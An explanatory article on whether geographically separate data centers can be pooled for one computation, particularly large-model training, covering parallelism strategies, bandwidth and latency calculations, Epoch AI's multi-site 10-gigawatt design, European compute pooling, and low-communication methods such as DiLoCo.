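# Can Geographically Dispersed Data Centers Be Combined into One Large Computation?

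## Why some computations can be split between sites and others cannot

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses many computers, with their power supply, cooling and network. Developers of large AI models fill data centers with graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out many simple arithmetic operations at once. One chip would take far too long to train such a model, so thousands share the work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of around 16,000 GPUs for about two months. The chips in such a cluster have traditionally been at one site, meaning a single data center or a campus of adjoining data centers, with fast internal links.

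People often state computing power as a total over many sites. For example, an alliance with twenty sites of 10,000 chips each could use them as one machine of 200,000 chips for some computations, but only as twenty separate machines for others. This depends on how often the parts of the computation need results from one another, how much data those results contain, and how much the links between the sites can carry.

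To "combine" the sites could mean any of the following:

- one run synchronized at every step, in which all the sites work on a single computation and exchange results each time it advances, perhaps once a second or more often;
- one run synchronized occasionally, in which the sites still produce a single result, such as one trained model, but each works alone for a long stretch before they bring their versions into agreement (for model training, such methods do exist);
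- many independent jobs that serve one purpose, in which each site works through its own share and someone collects the results at the end.

Ordinary internet connections suffice for most independent jobs. A run synchronized at every step demands far more of the links.

### Independent jobs and coupled ones

Rendering an animated film is an example of independent jobs, because no frame depends on any other. A 90-minute film at 24 frames a second has 129,600 frames, so each of twenty sites would receive 6,480. If one machine takes an hour to render a frame, a site with 270 machines would finish its share in a day but would need twenty days to render the whole film alone. The sites don't need to exchange data during rendering, so a slow link adds only a little time at the end, when the frames are collected.

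Computer scientists call a task like this embarrassingly parallel: it splits into jobs that need nothing from one another until their results come together. Liao (2026), in *Many Processors, Still One Computer*, places two common kinds of scientific computing in this group. Monte Carlo simulations repeat a calculation with many random inputs, and parameter sweeps repeat it with many different settings; in both, the only exchange is one combination of results at the end. (Liao works at Huawei, and his paper argues for Huawei's own hardware, but his sorting of tasks does not depend on that.)

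Adding sites increases the number of jobs completed per day but does not make any single job faster. A film frame that takes an hour to render still takes an hour. Each job also has to fit within one site. A film frame easily does, but a job that involves a very large AI model may not.

Simulating the air over a continent is harder to split between sites. Each site could take one block of the atmosphere, but air moves between blocks during each interval of simulated time, so no site can compute the next interval until it has its neighbours' new values. If the intervals are short and the links slow, the chips spend most of their time waiting for these values. A computation is tightly coupled if its parts must exchange results so often that slow links leave the chips mostly idle.

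There is a standard way to estimate the cost. Liao builds on a model by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in which a parallel computation proceeds in rounds: every part computes on its own data, the parts exchange what they need, and all of them wait until the exchange is complete. The time for one round is roughly

*T = w + V/W + l*

where *w* is the computing time of the slowest part, *V* the volume of data exchanged, *W* the bandwidth (how much data the link carries per second) and *l* the delay of the synchronization itself, which depends on latency (how long a signal takes to arrive). If *w* is an hour and the other two terms come to a second, distance hardly matters. If *w* is a millisecond, the same second is ruinous. And because *w* belongs to the slowest part, one slow site holds up all the others.

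Giving each site a larger part of the problem helps, up to a point. Doubling the edge of a three-dimensional block gives a site eight times as much to compute but, as Liao notes, only four times as much border to exchange. But a network in which a few members have enormous numbers of links cannot be cut into pieces with small borders. Liao advises keeping the work of tracing connections through such a network inside one tightly linked group of machines.

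He also cautions that whether a computation can be split depends on the algorithm, not the problem. A program can compute the gravity between stars pair by pair, so that every part needs data from every other, or it can treat each distant group of stars as a single object, so that the parts exchange very little. A claim that some task "cannot" be split may therefore only mean that nobody has found the right method yet. Methods for training AI models are a current example.

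### One training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. In pre-training, the first and most communication-heavy stage of building one, the model learns from an enormous body of text by predicting each next token (a word or a piece of a word). Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a handbook on training, divides a training step on a single chip into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. When several copies of the model learn together, an exchange comes in before the update:

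1. Forward pass. The chips run a batch of text through the layers from first to last and compare the model's predictions with the actual text. This yields one number, the loss, which measures the error.
2. Backward pass. Going from the last layer back to the first, the chips compute a gradient for every weight: how much, and in which direction, the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.
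3. Gradient exchange. Each copy has processed different text and so has different gradients. The copies send these to one another and average them.
4. Update. A rule called the optimizer adjusts every weight according to the averaged gradients. All copies began the step with the same weights and make the same adjustment, so they end it identical.

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so two sites cannot run steps 500 and 501 at the same time. They can only divide the work within a step, and a step is short. In *How to Scale Your Model*, Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025) calculate that roughly 18,800 of Google's TPU v5p chips could train Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens in about 17 days. With 16 million tokens per batch, that training takes some 940,000 steps, so each step has about 1.6 seconds. If the data the chips need from one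 another takes longer than that to arrive, the chips have to wait.

### What the different kinds of parallelism send

The simplest way to divide a step is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own part of the batch. The replicas don't communicate during the forward pass. They exchange gradients once per step, and this exchange can overlap with computation because the last layer's gradients are ready first and can be sent while the chips are still working backward through the earlier layers. Austin and colleagues describe this traffic as off the "critical path", meaning that no later operation in the pass has to wait for it.

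The replicas exchange a lot of data, though, because there is one gradient for each weight. For a model with 405 billion weights, a full set of gradients at two bytes each comes to 810 gigabytes (GB). This volume stays the same however much text a replica processes between exchanges, so a replica that handles twice as many tokens per step does twice the computing for the same traffic. For Google's largest TPU clusters, called pods, of 8,960 chips each, *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that each pod must process at least about 71,000 tokens per step for the computing to take longer than the exchange over the data-center network. This is easy to meet, since Hugging Face gives 4 to 60 million tokens as the usual batch for recent models. The minimum is inversely proportional to bandwidth, so at a hundredth of the bandwidth it would be about 7 million tokens per pod. Developers can't enlarge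 the batch indefinitely to compensate, because past what researchers call the critical batch size, additional text in a batch improves the model less and less, as Epoch AI explains.

Data parallelism alone is not enough for large models, because a replica is far too big to fit on one chip. By Hugging Face's figures, a model of only 7 billion weights needs 112 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer data, while a widely used NVIDIA chip, the H100, has 80 GB of memory. For a model of 405 billion weights, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's training software, gives a total of about 12,900 GB, including the intermediate results that the chips must store during a step. That is the memory of about 160 H100s. Developers therefore also split each replica across chips, which they can do in several ways.

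Tensor parallelism splits the individual matrix multiplications within a layer across several chips. Each chip computes a piece, and the chips must exchange and combine their intermediate results before the next operation can start. This happens several times in every layer. Austin and colleagues find that even on a pod's fast internal links, communication becomes the bottleneck for most models beyond 8 to 16 chips.

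Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few. Different chips hold different experts, so in every such layer the chips must send each token's data to the right experts and return the results, in both the forward and backward passes. The Megatron Core report warns that this traffic may take up 30 to 50% of the time for a step when it leaves the group of chips with the fastest links.

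In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a block of consecutive layers. It passes its output to the group with the next block, and gradients come back in the opposite direction. The groups send much less data this way, and only to their neighbours, but a group sits idle at the start and end of each step while it waits for work. Engineers shorten the idle periods by feeding the batch through in small portions.

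Training teams match these methods to the network. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its model family, puts tensor parallelism innermost, usually within one server, followed by a method that splits long texts between chips, then pipeline parallelism, and finally data parallelism, which is outermost because it tolerates delay best. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) extends the same order to two data centers in a design on paper. The design uses 18-way tensor parallelism inside each rack, a 134-stage pipeline between racks, and 696 replicas, half in each data center, for a total of nearly 1.7 million chips. Only gradient traffic has to travel between the two sites.

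In this arrangement, a site can contribute to a shared run if it can hold at least one replica and exchange gradients quickly enough. The first condition is easier to meet. The Megatron Core report trains DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, on 256 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, while each of the alliance's sites has 10,000 chips. Exchanging gradients quickly enough is harder, especially for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for any one token, but all of them have to be kept in sync across replicas. For each token, it therefore has roughly 18 times as many gradients to exchange as an ordinary model that needs the same amount of computing.

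### How links weaken with distance

The bandwidth available to a GPU drops sharply once data leaves its rack, only a few metres from the chip. In NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, each chip has 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth to the others in the rack and 800 gigabits per second, or 0.1 TB/s, beyond it. The drop is probably about ninefold rather than the 18-fold these figures suggest, because the larger figure counts traffic in both directions, according to Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack Scale AI Architecture*, while manufacturers normally quote network speeds for one direction. For the successor system, Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s inside the rack and 0.45 TB/s outside it, a gap of nearly seven to one. The Megatron Core report says bandwidth is usually five to ten times lower between servers than within them.

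NVIDIA designs around this gap by keeping tensor and expert traffic inside the rack and letting gradient traffic out. In the paper design above, 7.82 GB of tensor-parallel traffic takes 8.2 milliseconds on the rack's links, and the chips cannot compute during that time. On a link nine times slower, the same traffic would take about 74 milliseconds.

Within one building, a chip can send one gigabyte in about a millisecond over its rack's links and 10 milliseconds over the network beyond the rack. Sending the same gigabyte over a good home internet connection of one gigabit per second takes 8 seconds. No single figure applies between sites, because thousands of chips share each line and the owners can pay for more lines.

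Operators can buy more bandwidth, but they can do little to reduce latency over long distances. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal needs at least 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. Epoch AI assumes a delay of 9 microseconds (millionths of a second) per exchange inside a cluster, and four tensor-parallel exchanges per layer in each step. A model of 120 layers then has 480 exchanges, one after another, which together take about 4 milliseconds. If each exchange had to cross 1,000 kilometres, they would take 2.4 seconds, which is longer than the whole 1.6-second step in the Llama example. Data parallelism waits for only one exchange per step, so the same distance adds 5 milliseconds, or a small multiple of that if the data has to make several hops. Its main problem over long distances is bandwidth.

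### Amdahl's law

Even with perfect links, some part of a job may not divide at all. Somebody has to prepare the data, hand out the work and merge the results, and parts of this may have to run in one place while everything else waits. Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, gives the consequence. If a fraction *p* of the work divides evenly over *n* sites and the rest does not divide, the speed-up is

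*1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)*

If 95% of the work can be divided between sites, twenty sites finish about 10 times as fast as one. The other 5% takes as long as it did on one site, and now makes up more than half of the running time. A hundred sites finish about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of sites can make the work 20 times as fast.

The law leaves out communication between sites, which reduces the speed-up further. Suppose each site adds communication that takes half a percent of the original running time. The speed-up is then 5.3 with fourteen sites, 5.1 with twenty and 3.7 with forty, so past a certain point adding sites slows the computation.

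Amdahl's argument is pessimistic if the amount of work is not fixed. If a job keeps twenty sites busy for an hour, and three of those minutes are indivisible, a single site would need those three minutes plus twenty times the other 57, or just over 19 hours. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, argued against Amdahl that people with more machines usually take on bigger problems, and that the indivisible part often stays about the same size. An alliance that wants to search twenty times as many possibilities in the same time can use nearly all of its sites' capacity, but one that wants to finish a fixed calculation twenty times sooner will probably be disappointed.

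### Multi-site training and internet training

The term "distributed training" is used for two different things. In multi-site training, one organization trains one model across several of its own sites, as some frontier developers already do. In internet training, many contributors join their machines over ordinary internet connections. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy discussions often conflate the two, and propose calling the first "distributed" and the second "decentralised".

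Runs across one owner's sites and runs over the internet both rely mainly on data parallelism, and both benefit from methods that synchronize less often. A single owner can buy the same chips for every site, lease fibre between them and decide when a run starts. Kryś and colleagues point to large amounts of unused fibre in the United States that big cloud companies could use. The organizers of an internet run, however, have to use whatever machines and connections people have to offer, and machines may drop out during the run. If anyone may join without approval, the other participants also need a way to check that newcomers have done the work they report.

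The most impressive totals come from volunteer projects, but the kind of work they did matters a great deal. Folding@home, which used computers lent by the public to simulate proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak and was the first pool of computers to pass 10^18 FLOP per second (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). Kryś and colleagues cite it as a precedent for pooling on this scale but caution against treating the figure as capacity for AI training, because the workloads are so different.

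The alliance with twenty sites falls between the two types. Like a multi-site run, it would use large, professionally operated clusters, each able to hold many replicas. But it has no single owner, so its members would first have to agree on whose model to train, who may see the weights and who pays for the lines between the sites.

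## Calculations of what the links between sites would have to carry

Suppose two sites each hold a replica of a model with 100 billion weights and synchronize at every step. At 16 bits per gradient, a full set of gradients is 1.6 terabits (trillion bits), and each site has to send one set to the other. This takes 160 seconds over a line of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), the speed that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives for an enterprise internet connection. Over a line of 10 terabits per second (Tbps), it takes 0.16 seconds. If the chips need four seconds to compute a step and stand idle during the exchange, the bandwidth determines how much of their time they spend computing:

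| Bandwidth between sites | Time to send 1.6 terabits | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbps | 160 seconds | 2% |
| 100 Gbps | 16 seconds | 20% |
| 1 Tbps | 1.6 seconds | 71% |
| 10 Tbps | 0.16 seconds | 96% |

The exchanges for all 940,000 steps of the Llama 3 70B example above would take nearly five years at 10 Gbps and less than two days at 10 Tbps.

10 Gbps is very little bandwidth by the standards of a data center. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training run on a cluster in Munich where each eight-GPU server has 3.2 Tbps of bandwidth to the other servers. At that rate, a server could receive all 1.6 terabits in half a second.

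Each site has to receive more data when there are more than two. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that adding up one number from each of *n* participants and giving them all the total takes at least 2(*n* − 1) messages: *n* − 1 before any participant can have the complete sum, and another *n* − 1 to pass it to the others. Each participant therefore receives 2(*n* − 1)/*n* numbers per weight on average. With two sites, each receives one full set of gradients; with twenty, each receives an average of 1.9 sets.

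The bandwidth a run needs is the volume of gradients divided by the time its owners are willing to wait. If they accept a 5% delay on a four-second step, the exchange can take up to 0.2 seconds, and the two sites need 8 Tbps. Researchers have found ways to send less data or send it less often, but the calculations in this section assume a full exchange at every step.

### Critical batch size

The four seconds in this example depend on how much text the chips process per step, and there is a limit to how much is worth processing.

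The gradient from one batch is an estimate, based on a sample of text, of how the weights should change. With a small batch the estimate is noisy, so doubling the batch makes each step about twice as useful, and the model reaches the same loss in half as many steps. Once the estimate is fairly precise, more text adds little to it. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a formula:

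*D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)*

Here *B* is the batch size, *D* the number of tokens the run needs to reach a given loss, *D_min* the smallest number that could reach it, and *B_crit* the critical batch size. A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of both tokens and steps. At four times that batch size, it needs five times the minimum number of tokens and 1.25 times the minimum number of steps. Few developers would pay two and a half times as much to cut the number of steps by about 38%.

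A run that has to finish in time *T* takes *D/B* steps, so each step can last *T × B/D*. A larger batch therefore gives the sites more time to send the same gradients, but this benefit ends when the batch reaches its critical size. Adding sites then shortens each step without shrinking the exchange. In the 10 Tbps case above, sixteen times as many chips would cut the computing time per step from 4 seconds to 0.25, and the 0.16-second exchange would take up nearly 40% of each step.

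The size of the critical batch is therefore very important. Bergsma and colleagues find that it grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens and hardly depends on model size. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) finds that the optimal batch, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens, grows somewhat faster, with about the 0.57th power of the token count. (Schaipp's formula assumes that model size makes no difference, but its result almost exactly matches an earlier law that other researchers derived from the same runs.) So a developer who trains the same model on more text can use larger batches and has more time per step.

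### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI asked whether developers could split a training job among many smaller sites if it needed 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. Its design places data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Epoch AI doubts that these plants would provide that much power and uses them to show roughly how much is available.

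Ten gigawatts would run about 51,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% of their peak speed, these would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about a hundred times as much as xAI used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines using this computing to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens of text. It chose pure pre-training as the hardest case. In practice, much of the computing would probably go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which are easier to divide between sites.

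The time available for each training step depends on the critical batch size. Epoch AI extrapolates from *Power Lines* to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so training on 2,000 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, the sites must complete a step every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows about 5% of that time, or 250 milliseconds, for the exchange between sites, so the run would take at most five days longer even if none of the exchange overlapped with computing.

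The sites form a ring for the exchange. They cut the gradients into 23 pieces, and each piece travels around the ring while every site adds its own values. Once a piece holds the complete sum, it travels on until all the sites have a copy. Because the pieces travel in both directions at once, each link carries about one full set of gradients each way. The delay has two parts:

- Signal delay. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each site's switches add about 28 microseconds, which hardly matters with 23 sites but would with thousands.
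- Transmission. A full set of gradients for 72 trillion weights is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a thousand terabits). Over links of 6 petabits per second, sending it takes about 190 milliseconds.

Together these come to about 220 milliseconds, within the limit.

Links of 6 petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 Tbps and would take almost 6 seconds for each exchange. The racks have enough network capacity to fill such links. The smallest site has about 1,530 racks, whose network ports total 44 petabits per second, and its two links need 12. The design needs so much bandwidth partly because its model is a mixture of experts. An ordinary model with 4 trillion weights would use about the same computing per token but need only about 330 Tbps.

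The weakest part of the calculation is probably the batch of 1.1 billion tokens. The largest batch DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3 was 63 million tokens. If larger batches were not useful, the run would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and a 220-millisecond exchange at each step would nearly double its length. The experiments behind the extrapolation were also tiny. One of the larger models in *Power Lines* had 3.3 billion weights and about 100 billion training tokens, a twenty-thousandth of the number of tokens Epoch AI assumes. Small differences between formulas grow over such a gap. Among the published laws for the optimal batch that Schaipp compares, Schaipp's own and one from DeepSeek differ by a factor of about three at 100 billion tokens and by more than nine at 2,000 trillion.

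A stricter definition of the critical batch size would leave the design less margin but wouldn't rule it out. Bergsma and colleagues define it as the batch size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens. They also quote a law by Zhang and colleagues, who set the cut-off at 20% extra tokens. For 2,000 trillion tokens, that law gives a batch of about 350 million tokens and steps of about 1.5 seconds. The exchange would then lengthen the run by 14% instead of 5%. To get back to 5%, the links would have to carry almost 22 petabits per second, and two of them would use up nearly all the network ports at the smallest site. Epoch AI points out that network devices that add up the gradients themselves could halve the load on the ports.

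### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million. Laying fibre underground costs about $53,000 per kilometre, and the 120 fibre pairs the design needs add $6,700 per kilometre, bringing the whole ring to about $290 million. Each site also needs about 240 switches at a little over $20,000 each, which adds $120 million across all sites.

Epoch AI puts the cost of building the data centers, excluding the chips, at $90 billion. According to a footnote, this is based on 7.7 GW of computing power at $11.7 million per megawatt. Applying the article's rounded price of $12 million per megawatt to the full 10 GW would give $120 billion, but the price covers only power that reaches the computing equipment, and the 10 GW includes cooling and other overhead. Dividing 10 GW by the article's overhead factor of 1.35 gives 7.4 GW of computing power and a cost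 of $87 billion. The network would cost less than half a percent of any of these totals.

However, the list of costs covers fibre, casing and switches but seems to omit the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 Gbps per channel, a link of 6 petabits per second has 7,500 channels, each with a transceiver at both ends, so 23 links need about 345,000. If they cost $10,000 each (a round number for illustration), they would add about $3.5 billion, more than eight times the stated cost of the whole network. The network would then come to about 4% of construction costs. A builder spending $150 billion on racks could still afford that, so Epoch AI's main conclusion holds.

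### Why companies would still prefer one campus

Epoch AI does not expect developers to choose such a design if they can avoid it. Every long-distance link is one more thing that can fail, and scheduling the work, synchronizing the sites and saving the state of the run all become harder. The builders would need to work with many permitting authorities and find skilled workers in each place, and permits for fibre across state lines would be complex.

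A single campus is also a safer choice if training methods change. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but the reverse is not true. Epoch AI thinks current trends favour dispersal, but a new method could need more communication than the links between 23 scattered sites can carry.

The main reason to disperse anyway is electricity. Utilities hesitate to build for a single large customer that might go bankrupt, and requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid already take over 55 months. Even the highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to get the largest sites they can and to spread a run over several only when no single site is big enough, probably for clusters above 10 GW.

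### The data-movement limit

Communication limits a training run even when all the chips are on one campus. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate how large such a run can get before moving data slows it down. For a three-month run on H100s, they put the limit at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Beyond this, each chip runs at less than 80% of the speed it could sustain alone. Larger runs are possible but wasteful up to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, where signals would take too long for the run to finish in three months.

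Epoch AI derives this upper limit from the number of steps in a run and the delay in each step. Training *N* weights on 20 tokens of text per weight, in batches of *B* tokens, takes 20*N/B* steps. In a model of 120 layers, the successive exchanges within a step take about 4 milliseconds, as calculated earlier, however many chips share the work. With batches of 4 million tokens, these delays alone would take up the whole three months for a model of about 400 trillion weights.

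The lower limit depends on several assumptions:

- The cluster consists of servers of eight H100s, with fast links inside each server and slower ones (NVIDIA's InfiniBand) between servers. If the fast links joined all the chips, the limit would rise to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP.
- The developer trains on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing.
- Batches start from around 4 million tokens and grow slowly, with the sixth root of the computing in the run.
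- The number of layers grows at about the same rate as the batch.

The growth of the batch matters by far the most, because in the simplified version of the model the limit rises with the square of the batch size. If batches grow with about the cube root of computing, as DeepSeek's researchers reported, the limit rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. Using the law by Zhang and colleagues, Epoch AI gets a limit of about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

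Later measurements suggest that the original assumption was too cautious. Under the 20-token rule, the number of tokens grows with the square root of computing. Bergsma and colleagues' critical batch then grows as computing to the power of about 0.23, and Schaipp's optimal batch to the power of about 0.28. Both grow faster than the sixth root (0.17) and slower than DeepSeek's 0.33. The true limit could well be noticeably higher than 2 × 10^28, though nobody has tested these laws near that scale.

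This also explains how Epoch AI can plan a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP over thousands of kilometres when the other estimate puts the limit for a single site at less than half of that. The dispersed design has 500 tokens per active weight instead of 20, a batch hundreds of times larger, and racks that join 72 chips instead of eight with fast links. It also assumes that communication problems within each site have been solved. If the batch stayed at 4 million tokens, each step of a 2 × 10^28 FLOP run would take about 0.12 seconds, and the 24 milliseconds of signal delay alone would lengthen it by a fifth.

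### Pooling Europe's chips

Nobody in the European Union has a site large enough for the biggest runs. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) estimate that Europe had operational chips equivalent to about 123,000 H100s at the beginning of 2026, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. Counting all confirmed and likely projects, they expect about 3.2 million in Europe by 2030 and at least 19.4 million in the United States.

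Europe's chips are also scattered. According to a policy brief by the think tank interface, the EU's 19 "AI factories" have up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, and the European Commission has proposed five "gigafactories" of at least 100,000 each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that a single US cluster, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele conclude that distributed training would greatly ease two of Europe's problems, securing power and getting member states to agree. Utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites, and those sites' connection requests can go through different national queues at the same time. Agreement would be easier because more member states would share the benefits. Distributed training would not add any chips, but it could determine whether Europe can use the chips it has for a frontier-scale run at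 all, because its individual clusters are too small.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 30% of that speed for 100 days, one AI factory with 25,000 of them could carry out a run of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and all 123,000 chips together about 3 × 10^26. Pooling would allow a run five times as large, but still smaller than the one that produced Grok 4 in 2025. The chips' other users would also have to do without them for over three months. Pooling looks more worthwhile for 2030, when 3.2 million H100-equivalents could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP on the same assumptions.

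Such a run in 2026 would need links with much less capacity than those in the American design. At 500 tokens per weight, 3 × 10^26 FLOP is enough to train an ordinary model of about 330 billion weights, whose gradients come to 5.2 terabits. If the sites used DeepSeek-V3's largest batch size, 63 million tokens, each step would last about 3.3 seconds, and the links would have to carry 30 to 40 Tbps to keep the delay to 5%. That is less than a fifth of the MAREA cable's capacity. A mixture-of-experts model with the same computation per token and DeepSeek-V3's proportions would need around 600 Tbps.

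### Existing sites at short notice

These calculations assume purpose-built networks. In Epoch AI's design, the fibre carries only training traffic, all the sites have the same racks, and each site gets a share of the batch in proportion to its computing power, so that they finish together. The design shows that physics and cost don't prevent the sites from working as one machine, but not that anyone could join twenty existing sites at short notice.

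*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes the difficulties of doing this with public supercomputers. The machines have different hardware, separate queues and access that expires on different dates. The sites share no file system or network, so the researchers had to work out how to divide the training text and exchange weights. They trained a single model across LUMI in Finland, Frontier in the United States and Snellius in the Netherlands, but it had only 0.6 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as the example at the start of this section.

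If an alliance synchronized its sites at every step over ordinary lines, it could train models of at most about 1.2 billion weights. This assumes that the sites reserve 100 Gbps between neighbours in a ring to exchange gradients, and accept a 5% delay on four-second steps. Any one of the sites could train such a model alone.

The long-distance cables may not be the main obstacle, since the 8 Tbps that a 100-billion-weight model needs is 4% of MAREA's capacity. But the cable's owners would have to free up that capacity, and someone would have to run fibre from each site to the nearest landing point or exchange and install optical equipment at both ends. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend that the European Commission start by commissioning a study of the fibre that crosses Europe's borders, so even the planning is at an early stage. An alliance that wants to train large models this way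 during a crisis would have to order the lines and equipment well before the crisis began.

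## Experiments with infrequent synchronization

In the 100-billion-weight example, two sites that exchange gradients at every step over a 10 Gbps line spend only 2% of their time computing. If they exchanged once every 100 steps, they would compute for 400 seconds and then wait for 160, which raises the share to 71%. Exchanging once every 500 steps would raise it to 93%. But the two replicas train on different text between exchanges and their weights drift apart, so the resulting model differs from the one ordinary data parallelism would have produced. Researchers can't calculate how much worse it is, so they have had to train models both ways and compare them.

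### How DiLoCo works

Most of these experiments use DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it at Google DeepMind from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All replicas start with the same weights.
2. Each replica trains alone for *H* steps on its own share of the text, with an ordinary optimizer. These are the inner steps.
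3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The replicas average these differences, and the average is the outer gradient.
4. An outer optimizer applies the outer gradient to the starting weights. All replicas copy the result and begin the next round.

A DiLoCo replica can be a whole site. The site's chips may hold many copies of the model, but these count as one replica because they synchronize with each other at every step, as usual, and only the exchange between sites is infrequent.

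If *θ* stands for the weights at the start of a round and *θ_1* to *θ_M* for the weights that the *M* replicas reach, the outer gradient is

*g = [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M*

The outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total *b* of past outer gradients and continues partly in their direction:

*θ_new = θ − η × (g + μ × b), where b = μ × b_old + g*

Here *η* is the outer learning rate, which sets the size of the update, and *μ* determines how much of the past carries over.

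For example, two replicas might train a model with a single weight, using *η* = 0.7 and *μ* = 0.9. The weight starts at 1.00. After *H* steps, one replica has moved it to 0.80 and the other to 0.90, so the outer gradient is the average of 0.20 and 0.10, or 0.15. There are no past rounds, so *b* is also 0.15, and the new weight is 1.00 − 0.7 × (0.15 + 0.135), or about 0.80. Simple averaging would have given 0.85. In the next round, the replicas might move the weight in opposite directions, to 0.76 and 0.82. The outer gradient is then only 0.01, but momentum from the first round still lowers the weight to about 0.70.

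Douillard and colleagues chose Nesterov momentum because it worked best in their tests. Simple averaging and Adam, a common optimizer for language models, both did poorly. The outer step has little theory behind it, since the outer gradient is generally not the true gradient of any function.

### The first results

In the main experiment of 2023, after a period of ordinary training, eight replicas trained a model of 150 million weights and synchronized every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same number of steps, the same amount of text, and 500 times as much communication. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better, and near these values a 1% change in loss changes perplexity by almost 3%.

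The comparison somewhat favored DiLoCo. The data-parallel run used batches of 4.2 million tokens, eight times the normal size in these experiments, and a model this small probably gains little from such large batches. When a single replica processed the same amount of text in normal batches, it reached a perplexity of 14.72. That run took eight times as many steps, which makes it impractical when training time matters, but it shows that the eight replicas learned less from the text than one replica could have.

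Increasing the number of replicas from eight to 64 only lowered perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96, even though it used eight times as much computing because each replica did a fixed number of steps. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. It also made little difference whether all replicas trained on similar text or each had its own range of topics, which would help an alliance whose members can't share all their data.

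### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data the sites send but not the peak. When the replicas do synchronize, they send changes for all the weights at once and stand idle until the exchange is complete. The line in the example above is empty for 400 seconds and then holds everyone up for 160. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes:

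- Fragments. The replicas divide the model into groups of layers and synchronize one group at a time. With *H* = 100 and two fragments, they might exchange one after steps 100 and 200 and the other after steps 150 and 250. Every fragment still trains for 100 steps between synchronizations, but the line carries only half the model at a time.
- Overlap. The replicas keep training while a fragment is on its way. By the time the averaged version arrives, a few steps later, each replica has changed its own version further, so it blends the two.
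- 4-bit updates. The replicas send each number in the outer gradient with 4 bits instead of 32. They add the numbers up at full precision once they have received them.

The first two changes spread the same data over more time, which lowers the peak. The third reduces the total amount of data, which also lowers the peak.

If the two sites divide their 100 billion weights into 25 fragments and send one every four steps, they send a fragment every 16 seconds. At 4 bits per weight, a fragment is 16 gigabits, so a 1 Gbps line is just enough to send each one before the next is due. By comparison, synchronizing at every step with a 5% delay required 8 Tbps.

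By the same reasoning, the alliance with twenty sites could train much larger models. With 100 Gbps between neighbours and synchronization at every step, it could train models of about 1.2 billion weights. If it used fragments and overlap with *H* = 100, and steps still took four seconds, the lines would have 400 seconds for each full exchange instead of 0.2. This would be enough for a model of about 2.4 trillion weights, even with 16-bit updates. The limit would then probably be the quality of the resulting model rather than the capacity of the lines.

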